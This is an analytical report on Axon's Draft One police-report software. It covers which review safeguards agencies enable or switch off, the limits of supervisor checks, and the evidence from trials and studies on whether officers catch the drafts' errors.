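A supervisor who wasn't at the scene can still catch many problems by reading the report. She can notice that the times don't add up, that the report never says what the customer allegedly stole, or that the officer describes an arrest after entering "no arrest". She can also ask why the officer searched someone if the report gives no reason. But she can't tell from reading it that the report wrongly calls the clerk an eyewitness, omits the receipt, or includes a warning the officer never gave.

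AI drafts may remove some of the clues that supervisors rely on. LensLock, which sells police body cameras, says that supervisors often return reports for missing information, unclear timelines or formatting, and that AI drafts can reduce this back-and-forth. That saves time if the report is accurate. But a confusing timeline can also mean the officer was careless, and a supervisor may ask fewer questions about a report that reads smoothly.

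A supervisor can find the other errors only by checking the recording, and she won't have time to do this for every report. If six officers each submit four reports in a shift, with 20 minutes of footage per report, watching it all would take eight hours. Checking a sample is more realistic. Redfearn told the COPS Office that Boulder would compare reports with body camera footage in monthly audits, and that a first-line supervisor would check that each report matched what was seen.

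If an auditor checks 20 randomly chosen reports and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate was below 1 percent, she would need to check about 300 reports without finding a serious error. Both figures assume that she notices every serious error. A small monthly audit could still discourage careless work, and its results would become more informative as they accumulated.

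Boulder's public page on Draft One describes Axon's own study of report quality but gives no results from the monthly audits. None of the agencies described here is known to have published how often officers skipped required footage, submitted a report that a supervisor later found to be false, or changed a category after the software blocked them. Agencies could count the category changes from logs they already have.

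## Which safeguards agencies leave on and which they switch off

An agency's written rules tell officers how to use the software, but an administrator's choices on a single settings page decide which of the software's safeguards officers actually encounter. News stories often describe missing safeguards as "disabled". That word can cover three different situations:

- The agency switched the safeguard off after using it, so someone had a working control and decided against it.
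- The agency never switched it on, because the setting is optional. This may have been a decision, or nobody may have thought about it.
- The agency kept the safeguard but weakened it, for example by having the minimum-edit rule recommend changes instead of requiring them.

The same error can reach a final report in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If most agencies have never opened the settings page, Axon could fix much of the problem by changing the defaults. That would change little at agencies that tried a safeguard and rejected it.

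### The defaults and who can change them

The table shows how Draft One's controls are set unless an agency changes them, based mainly on Axon's May 2026 guide.

| Control | Default | What the agency can change |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | On | Nothing, as far as the guide shows |
| Sign-off | On | The wording |
| Scope limit | On for felonies and arrests only | Lift either block or add others |
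| Planted errors | Off | Turn them on |
| Minimum edits | Off | Turn the rule on, choose a threshold, and block or only warn |
| Disclaimer | Disputed (see below) | Turn it on or off, or reword it |
| Keeping the original draft | Off | Turn it on and choose when drafts are deleted |

Anyone with permission to edit the agency's settings can change these controls, while officers without it can't. That person doesn't need permission to use Draft One, so they may never have written a report with it. The guide doesn't mention any need for approval from Axon, a prosecutor or a second administrator.

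Axon's statements about whether its disclaimer is on by default appear to conflict. In July 2025, it told Ars Technica that a customizable disclaimer was on "by default" (Belanger, 2025, *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*). But Axon's May 2025 guide and its 2026 guide both describe the footer as something an administrator enables. Axon may switch the footer on when it sets up a new customer, or it may have meant that agencies which enable a footer can use Axon's standard text, an option the guide calls the "Default footer". An agency without a footer must have removed it if the footer starts on, but may never have considered one if it starts off.

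Some agencies also began using Draft One before the disclosure option was ready. EFF found that the district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, had suggested a disclosure in every AI-assisted report, but Axon hadn't finished the feature when police in Campbell, a city in that county, introduced the software.

Whenever someone changes a Draft One setting, the agency's audit trail in Axon Evidence records who did it and which settings they changed. In its template for public records requests, EFF says that a screenshot of the settings will suffice, and separately asks for the logs of the ten most recently active users. A screenshot shows only the settings on the day it was taken, and the logs would reveal a change only if one of those ten users had made it. A request for the agency-wide audit trail would be better, because the trail could show whether planted errors had ever been on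 and when an administrator turned them off.

### The Mother Jones investigation

The claim that police are disabling safeguards comes mainly from *Government Documents Show Police Disabling AI Oversight Tools*, an investigation by the journalist Tekendra Parmar that Mother Jones published in August 2025. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), which introduces an interview with Parmar, says the documents showed that police agencies had quietly turned off tools that indicate which reports AI had written. Many departments trying Draft One were not disclosing their use of AI, which could leave prosecutors and defense lawyers unaware of it, even though Axon had built safeguards into the software to prevent undisclosed use and remove AI errors.

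A department that never enabled a disclaimer is failing to disclose its use of AI, but it hasn't turned anything off. The defendant's lawyer is equally uninformed whether the department never enabled the disclaimer or turned it off, but the difference affects whether "disabling" fairly describes what the department did. Marketplace's summary doesn't name the departments or give their number, so it can't show how common each situation is.

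It can be difficult to find out which safeguards an agency uses. In *Axon AI*, a request posted on the records website MuckRock, Parmar (2024) asked police in Fort Collins, Colorado, for their Draft One settings, "including all opt-in features that the department has elected to use". The request also covered training materials, contracts, a sergeant's emails with Axon and every report drafted with the software since January 2024. The department asked for a fee and canceled the request when the fee went unpaid for 21 days. Parmar later asked to reopen it at a reduced price, but the department replied that it gave journalists no discount and that Parmar would have to file a new request.

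The phrase "opt-in features" suggests that Parmar knew from the start that some safeguards were optional. The request may also have been expensive because it was so broad. The settings fit on a few screens, whereas staff may have to read and redact every police report before releasing it. A request for only the settings and the agency's audit trail should cost much less.

### What is known about individual agencies

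The next table lists the settings and rules that records requests and news reports have revealed at 14 agencies. Some of the scope limits are agency rules that the software might not enforce.

| Agency | Control | State | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick, Colo. | Disclaimer | Switched off after being on | By July 2025 | EFF |
| Lafayette, Ind. | Disclaimer | Not required; unclear if ever on | Early 2025 | EFF |
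| Campbell, Calif. | Disclaimer | On, with Axon's wording | By July 2025 | EFF |
| Lake Havasu City, Ariz. | Disclaimer | Required | 2025 | EFF |
| Palm Beach County, Fla. | Disclaimer | Required, with changed wording | 2025 | EFF |
| Palm Beach County, Fla. | Scope limit | Tightened to incidents without a criminal charge | 2025 | EFF |
| Heber City, Utah | Planted errors | Off during trial | Late 2025 | Local press |
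| Summit County, Utah | Planted errors | On during trial | By late 2025 | Park Record |
| Lafayette, Ind. | Scope limit | Lifted | August 2024 | Associated Press |
| Fort Collins, Colo. | Scope limit | Lifted | August 2024 | Associated Press |
| Boulder, Colo. | Scope limit | Lifted after a narrower start | 2024 | Boulder Reporting Lab |
| Oklahoma City, Okla. | Scope limit | Kept, with violent crimes also excluded | 2024–2025 | Associated Press, COPS Office |
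| Fresno, Calif. | Scope limit | Misdemeanors only, with exceptions | Early 2025 | Miller |
| Eagan, Bloomington and Brooklyn Park, Minn. | Scope limit | Felonies excluded | Late 2025 | Government Technology |

Frederick is the clearest case of an agency switching off a disclaimer, but EFF doesn't report why it did so. EFF quotes an email that a Frederick administrator sent to Axon after receiving a records request about the reports: "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them." The email suggests the administrator disliked the attention, but it doesn't show that anyone switched off the disclaimer to avoid it.

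The scope limit is on by default, so the three agencies that lifted it also switched off a safeguard. Boulder lifted it after months of using the software on lesser crimes, but Lafayette and Fort Collins might have lifted it during setup, before any officer had worked under it.

There is much less evidence on planted errors. Heber City had them off during its trial, but they are optional, so the department may never have turned them on. In Campbell, EFF's description of the settings lists the sign-off, spoken notes and the footer as selected, but not planted errors or minimum edits. Those two were probably off, unless the screenshot showed only part of the page. Axon's chief executive has said most agencies told the company they wouldn't use planted errors, which is better evidence than these two cases that the setting is unpopular.

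### Can 14 agencies represent the rest?

The table covers 14 agencies, roughly 4 percent of the 326 that were piloting Axon's Draft One about a year after its launch. The true share is smaller because the software has spread since. Most of the 14 appear for only one control, and only five have a known position on disclaimers.

Two of those five, Frederick and Lafayette, didn't use a disclaimer. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of all agencies without one could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The sample isn't random, because EFF sent requests to dozens of agencies that it believed were using Draft One, and some claimed that their settings were exempt from disclosure. An agency with a disclaimer can also find its AI-assisted reports more easily, so it may be more likely to answer a request for them, which could make disclaimers look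 more common than they are. Journalists may create the opposite bias, because those looking for disabled safeguards have less reason to write about a department that uses every control.

The settings may also be out of date. Campbell can no longer omit a disclosure, because California now requires one. The table doesn't show whether officers in any of these places review their drafts. An agency might turn planted errors off but compare reports with recordings every month, or turn every setting on and never check.

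### Why an agency would leave a safeguard off

Axon sells Draft One largely on the time it saves. Axon says on its product page that officers spend up to 40 percent of their time writing reports, and offers to cut that in half. In 2024, Axon's *A closer look at Draft One* put the saving at an hour per officer per shift. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, has suggested that the software could free up 25 percent of an officer's time, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). Although these figures differ, Axon's focus on time encourages departments to judge the software by the hours it saves. Any safeguard that makes officers review their drafts will take up some of those hours.

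If a department writes 200 reports a day with the software and saves 22 minutes on each, the figure Axon's users gave the company, it saves about 73 hours a day. A safeguard that adds three minutes to every report takes back ten of those hours. Now suppose, with invented figures, that one draft in twenty contains a serious error and the safeguard helps officers catch an extra tenth of those errors. Officers would then spend ten hours a day on the safeguard to catch one more of the day's ten faulty drafts.

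That may be worthwhile for society, because a serious error could contribute to a wrongful conviction. But the department notices the ten hours every day and may never learn about the error. In the drill incident, careful review mainly benefits the customer whom the draft wrongly describes as a thief seen in the act. It also helps his lawyer and the judge, but none of them chooses the department's settings.

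Departments have some reasons of their own to want accurate reports. A false statement can ruin a good case or damage an officer's credibility in later ones. But these consequences are uncertain, may come a year after the officer saved her 22 minutes, and fall partly on the prosecutor's office.

Officers can be quick to complain when software slows them down. Techdirt, citing emails that Forbes obtained, describes a seven-month test in Lafayette of Form One, another Axon product, which fills in details such as names and addresses. One officer wrote that a simple form that used to take 30 seconds by hand now took three minutes because there were so many errors to fix. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the tool and implied that the finished version would be better. Form One doesn't write narratives, so the complaint isn't evidence of how accurate Draft One is. But officers who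 resent correcting the software's mistakes are unlikely to welcome a setting that inserts errors on purpose.

An agency that leaves off the disclaimer is probably trying to avoid questions, since including it takes the officer almost no time. Axon has shown that it understands this concern. At a roundtable that EFF quotes, the company's product manager said Draft One did not store original drafts because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. But a defense lawyer may need the same records that make extra work for a prosecutor.

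Axon has a commercial reason to keep the more demanding controls optional. If it made planted errors compulsory, it might lose more customers the way it lost Summit County, some of them to competitors without that setting.

### The case for letting agencies choose

In a written response posted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Axon says it builds in "specific controls that keep officers in-the-loop" and argues that clearly identifying the use of AI promotes public trust. On its product page, Axon advises agencies to discuss Draft One with local attorneys, and it supplies footer templates for disclosing its use. The company therefore recommends disclosure but leaves the decision to agencies.

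Some local choice makes sense because prosecutors disagree about the software. Santa Clara County's district attorney wanted a disclosure, Boulder's prosecutors wanted officers to use Draft One on more cases, and King County's prosecutors refused AI-assisted narratives. A single national limit on the software's scope would not suit all three. But their disagreement is a weak argument for letting agencies omit the disclaimer, because prosecutors need to know which reports are AI-assisted whether or not they accept them.

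A department might also reasonably reject planted errors because one could end up in evidence. That objection doesn't apply to disclaimers or minimum-edit requirements, which don't add false statements to the draft.

Some agencies argue that officers are answerable for their reports anyway. Dionne Waugh, a spokeswoman for the Boulder police, told Westword that every report is "still 100 percent the responsibility" of the officer who writes it. Smith told the Associated Press that prosecutors never want an officer on the stand to say, "The AI wrote that, I didn't." The sign-off, which agencies can't turn off, addresses this. But a disclaimer or a stored original makes it more likely that someone will find an error, so officers' responsibility is a better argument for keeping those controls than for dropping them.

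The best argument for letting agencies choose their safeguards is that an agency may have a better one of its own. A department that checks reports against a random sample of recordings could learn more about their accuracy than one that plants obvious errors in them, such as mentions of squirrels. But many agencies can't easily compare these options. The Federation of American Scientists points out that each of the more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States has to make its own decision about AI, without the expertise or resources to assess the products. Such an agency will probably keep many of Axon's default settings, so those defaults will often determine which safeguards its officers use.

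Axon could change those defaults and still let agencies choose their own settings. It could turn on disclaimers and the storage of original drafts for every new customer, and require an administrator to enter a reason before turning either off. The audit trail would then show when an agency had decided to turn off a safeguard and why.

### What Axon has changed since

Axon's guides from May 2025 and May 2026 describe nearly the same safeguards, with the same defaults. Axon made one small change to the scope limit, replacing "Other" with "Warrants" at the end of the list of incident types that an agency can block. An agency can now block the software for warrants by ticking a box, but it no longer has a box for incidents that fit none of the named categories.

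Neither guide describes a way to turn off placeholders or the sign-off, and the ACLU had already reported in December 2024 that the software always produced placeholders. Axon therefore doesn't appear to have made any optional safeguard compulsory during that year. Utah and California now legally require disclosure, but the software still lets administrators turn the footer off.

The most important change is the option to keep original drafts, which is available only to American agencies. Axon had defended not storing drafts, but now says in its guide that the feature supports legislation requiring agencies to keep them. Lawmakers seem to have brought about the change after criticism alone had failed to.

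Axon leaves draft storage off by default so that the software won't start saving drafts before an agency has updated its policies and retention schedules. That is a sensible precaution in a state that doesn't require agencies to keep drafts. In California, the bill that EFF described in July 2025 required agencies to keep the first draft for as long as the final report, but an agency that never changed the default setting would keep no drafts.

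An agency can also turn on draft storage but weaken it with a setting that deletes stored drafts when the agency deletes the recordings they came from. If a department keeps its recordings for two years and its reports for ten, the original draft of a report would disappear eight years before the report. Axon warns agencies in this position not to use the setting and to keep all drafts indefinitely instead.

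## Evidence on whether officers read and correct the drafts

No published study appears to have counted how many errors officers catch in drafts about their own incidents. Researchers have measured how long reports take and how good the finished reports look, and police departments have described their own trials. This evidence may not distinguish officers who check a draft from those who skim it.

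### The Manchester trial

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial of Draft One at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire. Ian Adams is a criminologist and former police officer, and Matt Barter is a lieutenant in the department. The researchers assigned 42 patrol officers to use the software and 43 to write reports as usual, then compared 755 reports. In May 2024, the officers in the AI group watched a 17-minute training video, which repeatedly stressed that they had to review and verify the drafts. It also told them to open the report in the records system before generating a draft, because the researchers timed each report from when the officer opened it to when she submitted it.

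The software did not significantly change that time. The table shows four of the analyses, with ranges calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Reports included | Number | Estimated effect of the software | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, in minutes | 755 | 30 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
| All, on a logarithmic scale | 755 | 2 percent faster | 20 percent faster to 20 percent slower |
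| Under four hours | 732 | 2 minutes slower | 6 faster to 10 slower |
| Under one hour | 496 | 0.4 minutes slower | 3 faster to 4 slower |

The estimate of 30 minutes is too imprecise to mean much, because a few reports stayed open for a very long time and dominated the average. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of about 47 minutes, but it was about 519. The logarithmic scale gives those reports less weight, so its result is more informative. A further analysis of 6,084 reports from a full year also found no significant effect.

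These results make large savings unlikely. Axon's users told the company that the software saved them 42 percent of their usual writing time. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* traces a figure of 82 percent to a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado. Adams suspected that figure was "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates. If officers had saved even 42 percent of the time they spent on the whole report, the trial would almost certainly have detected it. A saving of 10 percent is still possible. The trial tested a 2024 version of the software built on GPT-4 at a single department.

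### Why the time doesn't show review

The Manchester trial recorded only when officers opened and submitted their reports, not what they did in between. Techdirt explains the result by saying that officers spent the time they saved on writing removing irrelevant information, fixing inaccuracies and adding missing facts. If so, they were reviewing the drafts, but the result could have other explanations.

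Adams and colleagues point out that many officers already use templates for common incidents, so completing a draft may not differ much from what they did before. The narrative is also only part of a report. Officers have to enter details of every person they spoke to and every piece of evidence they collected, and the software may do little to speed that up.

Suppose a report takes 55 minutes, 45 for data entry and ten for the narrative. An officer who generates a draft, skims it and submits it might cut the narrative time to five minutes, saving only 9 percent of the total. The trial couldn't reliably have detected a saving that small, so its result is compatible with both careful review and hardly any.

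Some officers in the AI group may not have used the software for every report. Techdirt quotes Barter's explanation: "It was just easier to type the report themselves". The main analysis compared the two groups of officers, so a report that an officer in the AI group typed from scratch still counted as an AI-group report, even though there was no draft to review. The recorded time also included any time an officer left a report open while answering another call.

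Officers' own accounts may not be reliable evidence either. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast from the research institute RTI International, Adams says that about half the officers who used the software in the trial believed it had saved them time. He considers this belief false, but that may be too strong, because the average time saved could be zero even if some officers saved time and others lost it. Still, if officers can misjudge how long they spend on a report, they can probably also misjudge how carefully they check it.

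Studies of other tools have the same limitation. The ACLU quotes Adams's summary of a 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, in which a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. Officers might have spent those minutes correcting drafts or struggling with the software.

### How good the finished reports look

Axon's main evidence on quality is a double-blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, in which officers wrote one report of each pair with the system's help and the other without it. Kulkarni and colleagues recruited 24 experts with a background in law enforcement equity and inclusion, who scored the reports without knowing which were which. The average scores were:

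| Quality | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |
| Overall | 3.93 | 4.06 |

The differences in terminology (p = 0.033) and coherence (p = 0.019) were statistically significant by the usual standard. However, testing several qualities raises the chance that at least one will differ by luck. A common correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01, and both results are above that.

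The larger problem is that the list doesn't include accuracy. The paper doesn't describe the experts watching any footage, and without it they could judge completeness only by looking for apparent gaps. In the drill incident, the sentence "The clerk reported seeing the customer put a cordless drill in his bag" is coherent and uses suitable terminology. It would probably score as well as the true version, in which the clerk didn't see this happen.

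The experts also scored only the finished reports, so their ratings don't show how much of the quality came from the software and how much from the officer. A high score might mean that the draft was good and the officer left it alone, or that it was poor and the officer fixed it. If the experts had scored the original drafts too, Axon could have measured how much officers improved them.

In the 2026 experiment by Adams and colleagues, 92 supervisors rated reports from a randomized trial and couldn't tell which were AI-assisted. Across 354 evaluations, they rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams told the ACLU that the effect would move a report from roughly the 50th percentile to the 36th. The two kinds of report did not differ significantly on a combined measure of quality.

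This result needs the same caution as Axon's, because accuracy was only one of the six qualities rated. The researchers treat the AI-assisted reports' lower scores on all six as further evidence, but each report's six scores came from the same supervisor, so one bad impression could have lowered them all. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not how many errors it contained. The AI-assisted reports were more complex and harder to read, which may have made them seem less reliable.

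Still, it is the best available evidence on the perceived accuracy of finished reports, and it doesn't show that officers' review had brought the AI-assisted ones up to the usual standard. The supervisors were not lenient, approving only about 22 percent of the reports, but they approved both kinds at the same rate even though they rated the AI-assisted ones less accurate and less complete. A supervisor's approval is therefore poor evidence that an officer corrected the draft.

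### Has anyone checked the reports against footage?

Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, call the early evidence on the software's effectiveness "unpromising". According to the article's subtitle, studies find that AI can introduce errors into reports "even when officers review them". Adams's experiment is consistent with this, but it can't show whether a given error came from the software or whether the officer read the sentence containing it.

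The Carnegie Mellon exercise provides more direct evidence because the researchers knew which errors the reports contained. Experienced officers missed many of them, but the Federation of American Scientists gives no figure. The officers were also correcting prewritten reports, presumably about incidents they hadn't attended, so they couldn't rely on memory as they would at work. In a separate part of the project, the researchers tried three kinds of AI and found that error rates varied by product and by type of report, so a catch rate for one product might not apply to another.

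To find out whether errors survive review in practice, researchers need the draft, the final report and the footage of the same incident. With only two of them, they would always be missing something:

- The draft and the final report show what the officer changed, but not whether her changes were right.
- The final report and the footage show which errors remain, but not whether the software or the officer made them.
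- The draft and the footage show the software's errors, but not whether the officer corrected them.

None of the studies described here compares all three. *From Weapons to Events* comes closest in method because it checks AI-generated accounts of police body-camera video against the recordings. It tested several systems on 27 British recordings totaling 118 minutes. The footage didn't support 13.6 percent of the events the best system reported, and that system misattributed 27.7 percent of what people said. These figures can't be applied to Draft One because the systems analyzed video as well as sound and most of the recordings came from news outlets. The paper proposed having a person review the output but did not test this.

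### What police departments report

An officer in Australia caught a particularly serious error. Fradella and White cite an October 2026 story by Australia's ABC News about a test of Draft One on a past case. The draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats" against a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were no threats.

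This is the same kind of error as the missing "n't" in the drill incident, but far more dangerous. The officer's success shows that checking a draft against footage can work. But this officer was testing the software, so finding mistakes was part of the job. A patrol officer with more reports to finish would have less time to check and less reason to suspect a mistake. News stories also tend to cover errors that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many errors officers miss.

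Fradella and White report that officers piloting Draft One in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10 percent of a report's narrative themselves. The figure may be a requirement rather than a measure of how much officers typically wrote, because 10 percent is also the lowest threshold in Axon's minimum-edit rule.

Even an exact measurement of how much officers wrote wouldn't show how well they checked, because the amount of editing needed depends on what is wrong with the draft. If a 400-word draft wrongly says the clerk was an eyewitness, an officer can correct it by changing "reported seeing" to "did not see", about 1 percent of the words. A better measure would be the share of the draft's errors that the officer corrected, but someone would have to find the errors first.

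After a three-month trial of Draft One in Anchorage, Alaska, deputy chief Gina Burington told a city committee that the department had hoped for significant time savings but "did not find that to be the case", according to Alaska Public Media (2024). According to the EFF, she attributed this partly to the time officers spent reviewing the drafts, which suggests that many officers did more than click through them. But she was summarizing other people's work, and her account doesn't include how long they spent reviewing or how many errors they corrected.

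The Fort Collins police department, by contrast, found that reports took an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to the public broadcaster KQED. That 65 percent saving is smaller than the 82 percent in the department's testimonial. Officers may also have used the software for simpler incidents, which would make it look faster than it is.

If the eight-minute figure is right, officers have enough time to read and correct a 400-word draft, but not to replay a 20-minute recording. Anchorage's result was disappointing on time savings, but it is more reassuring than Fort Collins's about whether officers review the drafts. A department can get both large time savings and careful checking only if officers can find most errors from memory.

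Emails from Lafayette, Indiana, about Axon's form-filling tool, Form One, show that officers notice some AI errors. Techdirt, drawing on a July 2026 Forbes investigation, reports that the tool got names and license plates wrong even when they were clear in the footage. One officer wrote that it had "inaccuracies that I will have to edit". But a wrong plate on a short form is much easier to check than one false sentence in a fluent narrative, and these errors seem to have been frequent enough to keep officers alert. The emails also come from officers who spotted mistakes, so they don't show how often officers missed them.

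Officers may also become less careful as they get used to the software. In the RTI International podcast, Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, says that people are vigilant about a new tool's output and then become complacent. He offers no data from police reports, but the experiments on automation bias make his claim plausible. If he is right, officers may review drafts more carefully during a three-month trial like Anchorage's than they would later.

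### What the records can show

In mid-2025, agencies had few records to answer these questions because they had no stored drafts and no log of edits. The EFF objected that agencies should be keeping data to ensure that officers were editing the drafts. The next table compares what an agency could learn then with what it can learn now that Axon offers draft storage and usage lists.

| Question | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
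|---|---|---|
| Did an officer request a draft and sign for it? | Yes | Yes |
| Which officers use the software most? | Yes, but slow to compile at some agencies | Yes, from a usage list |
| What did the software write? | No | Yes, if the agency stores drafts |
| What did the officer change? | No | Yes, by comparing the stored draft with the final report |
| Did she read the parts she left unchanged? | No | No |
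| Is the final report accurate? | Only by checking other evidence | Only by checking other evidence |

The usage lists help identify reports to audit, but they only measure how much officers use the software and can't show whether officers review the drafts.

Agencies could learn slightly more from the logs they already have. If the entries carry times, as audit logs normally do, the gap between a request and a signature is the longest the officer could have spent reviewing the draft before signing. An officer who signs for a 600-word draft one minute after requesting it can't have read it properly. A gap of an hour doesn't show that she read it carefully, because she may have been answering another call. The method is also less reliable at agencies where officers sign first and then edit the text in Word. No agency described here has published such an analysis.

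Stored drafts are much more informative, and California may soon have the best collection of them because of SB 524. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on October 10, 2025, according to The Good Men Project. The Federation of American Scientists says it requires agencies to keep the AI's initial draft and an audit trail of later changes. Agencies that have followed the law since January 2026 should have nearly a year of drafts to compare with final reports and any surviving footage.

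Researchers would still need the agencies' cooperation, because California exempts police reports from public release. Some agencies may also have failed to turn on draft storage. Even with a complete set of drafts, researchers couldn't tell whether an officer had checked a true sentence or never read it, since it would be unchanged either way. They could tell only by seeing whether officers correct errors, so they need to know where the errors are.

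### A study that would settle it

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, fund studies of how well officers edit AI drafts and how departments can check quality. Its suggestions include comparing reports with footage and planting realistic errors. A randomized trial could combine these methods and also test the safeguards.

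The trial would need three groups of reports. Officers would write one group without AI, a second with Draft One's standard controls, and a third with an extra control, such as planted nonsense, a minimum-edit rule or a requirement to replay key passages. Manchester's method of randomly assigning officers would work for the unaided group. Draft One's settings apply to a whole agency, so an administrator could test an optional control by switching it on and off in randomly chosen months. Some officers might keep their careful habits after the control was switched off, which would make the control look less effective than it was. Assigning different agencies to different settings would avoid that problem but require many more agencies.

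The department would store every original draft. Trained coders would then take each incident in this order:

1. Watch the footage and write down the important facts.
2. Compare the final report with those facts, without knowing whether the officer used AI.
3. Open the original draft, if there is one, and identify which errors the officer corrected, missed or introduced.

Coders who watch the footage before reading a draft avoid the risk that the draft will influence their check. *From Weapons to Events* warns that its annotators may have overlooked events the AI had missed because they started from AI-generated descriptions and corrected them. Coders would also need a category for statements that the footage can neither confirm nor contradict, such as a smell the officer noticed.

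With this method, the researchers would know the errors without planting false statements in real reports, but they would need many reports. If officers normally correct half of the serious errors and an extra control raises this to 70 percent, the researchers would need about 93 serious errors in each AI group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If one draft in twenty contains a serious error, they would need about 1,860 drafts per group, or 5,580 reports including an unaided group of the same size. The officers in the Manchester trial wrote 6,084 reports in a year. At 20 minutes of footage per report, the coders would have to watch 1,860 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The number of reports needed would be somewhat higher, because reports by the same officer tend to resemble each other.

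A staged exercise could be much smaller. If every officer reviewed a draft with one known error, about 93 officers in each of two groups would be enough. Officers would probably catch a larger share of errors than they do at work, but if the safeguard made no difference even in an exercise, a department would have little reason to try it on real reports.

The unaided group is essential because officers also make mistakes when they write reports themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that the software makes 50 serious errors in every 1,000 drafts and officers correct 30 of them, leaving 20. If unaided officers make 30 serious errors per 1,000 reports, the AI-assisted reports are more accurate, even though officers missed 40 percent of the software's errors. If unaided officers make only 10, using AI doubles the number of serious errors. Both Axon and its critics would need the error rate for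 unaided officers to support their claims about accuracy, and neither has published it.

The trial should also last long enough to test Quinn's warning about complacency. Researchers could compare each officer's catch rate in the first month with her rate a year later. They should publish their measures and analysis plan in advance, as Manchester's researchers did, so that neither they nor Axon can choose a more flattering result afterwards. The Law Enforcement Subcommittee of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, an independent federal body, has drafted a checklist for field tests of police AI that offers a format for such a plan. The subcommittee notes that researchers, police departments and vendors will have to work together.

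Departments may be reluctant to take part, because any false statement that coders found in a final report could lead to a *Brady* disclosure about the officer who signed it. The researchers and prosecutors would need to agree before the study began on how to correct errors in live cases, because they couldn't ethically let a defendant plead guilty based on a statement they knew to be false.
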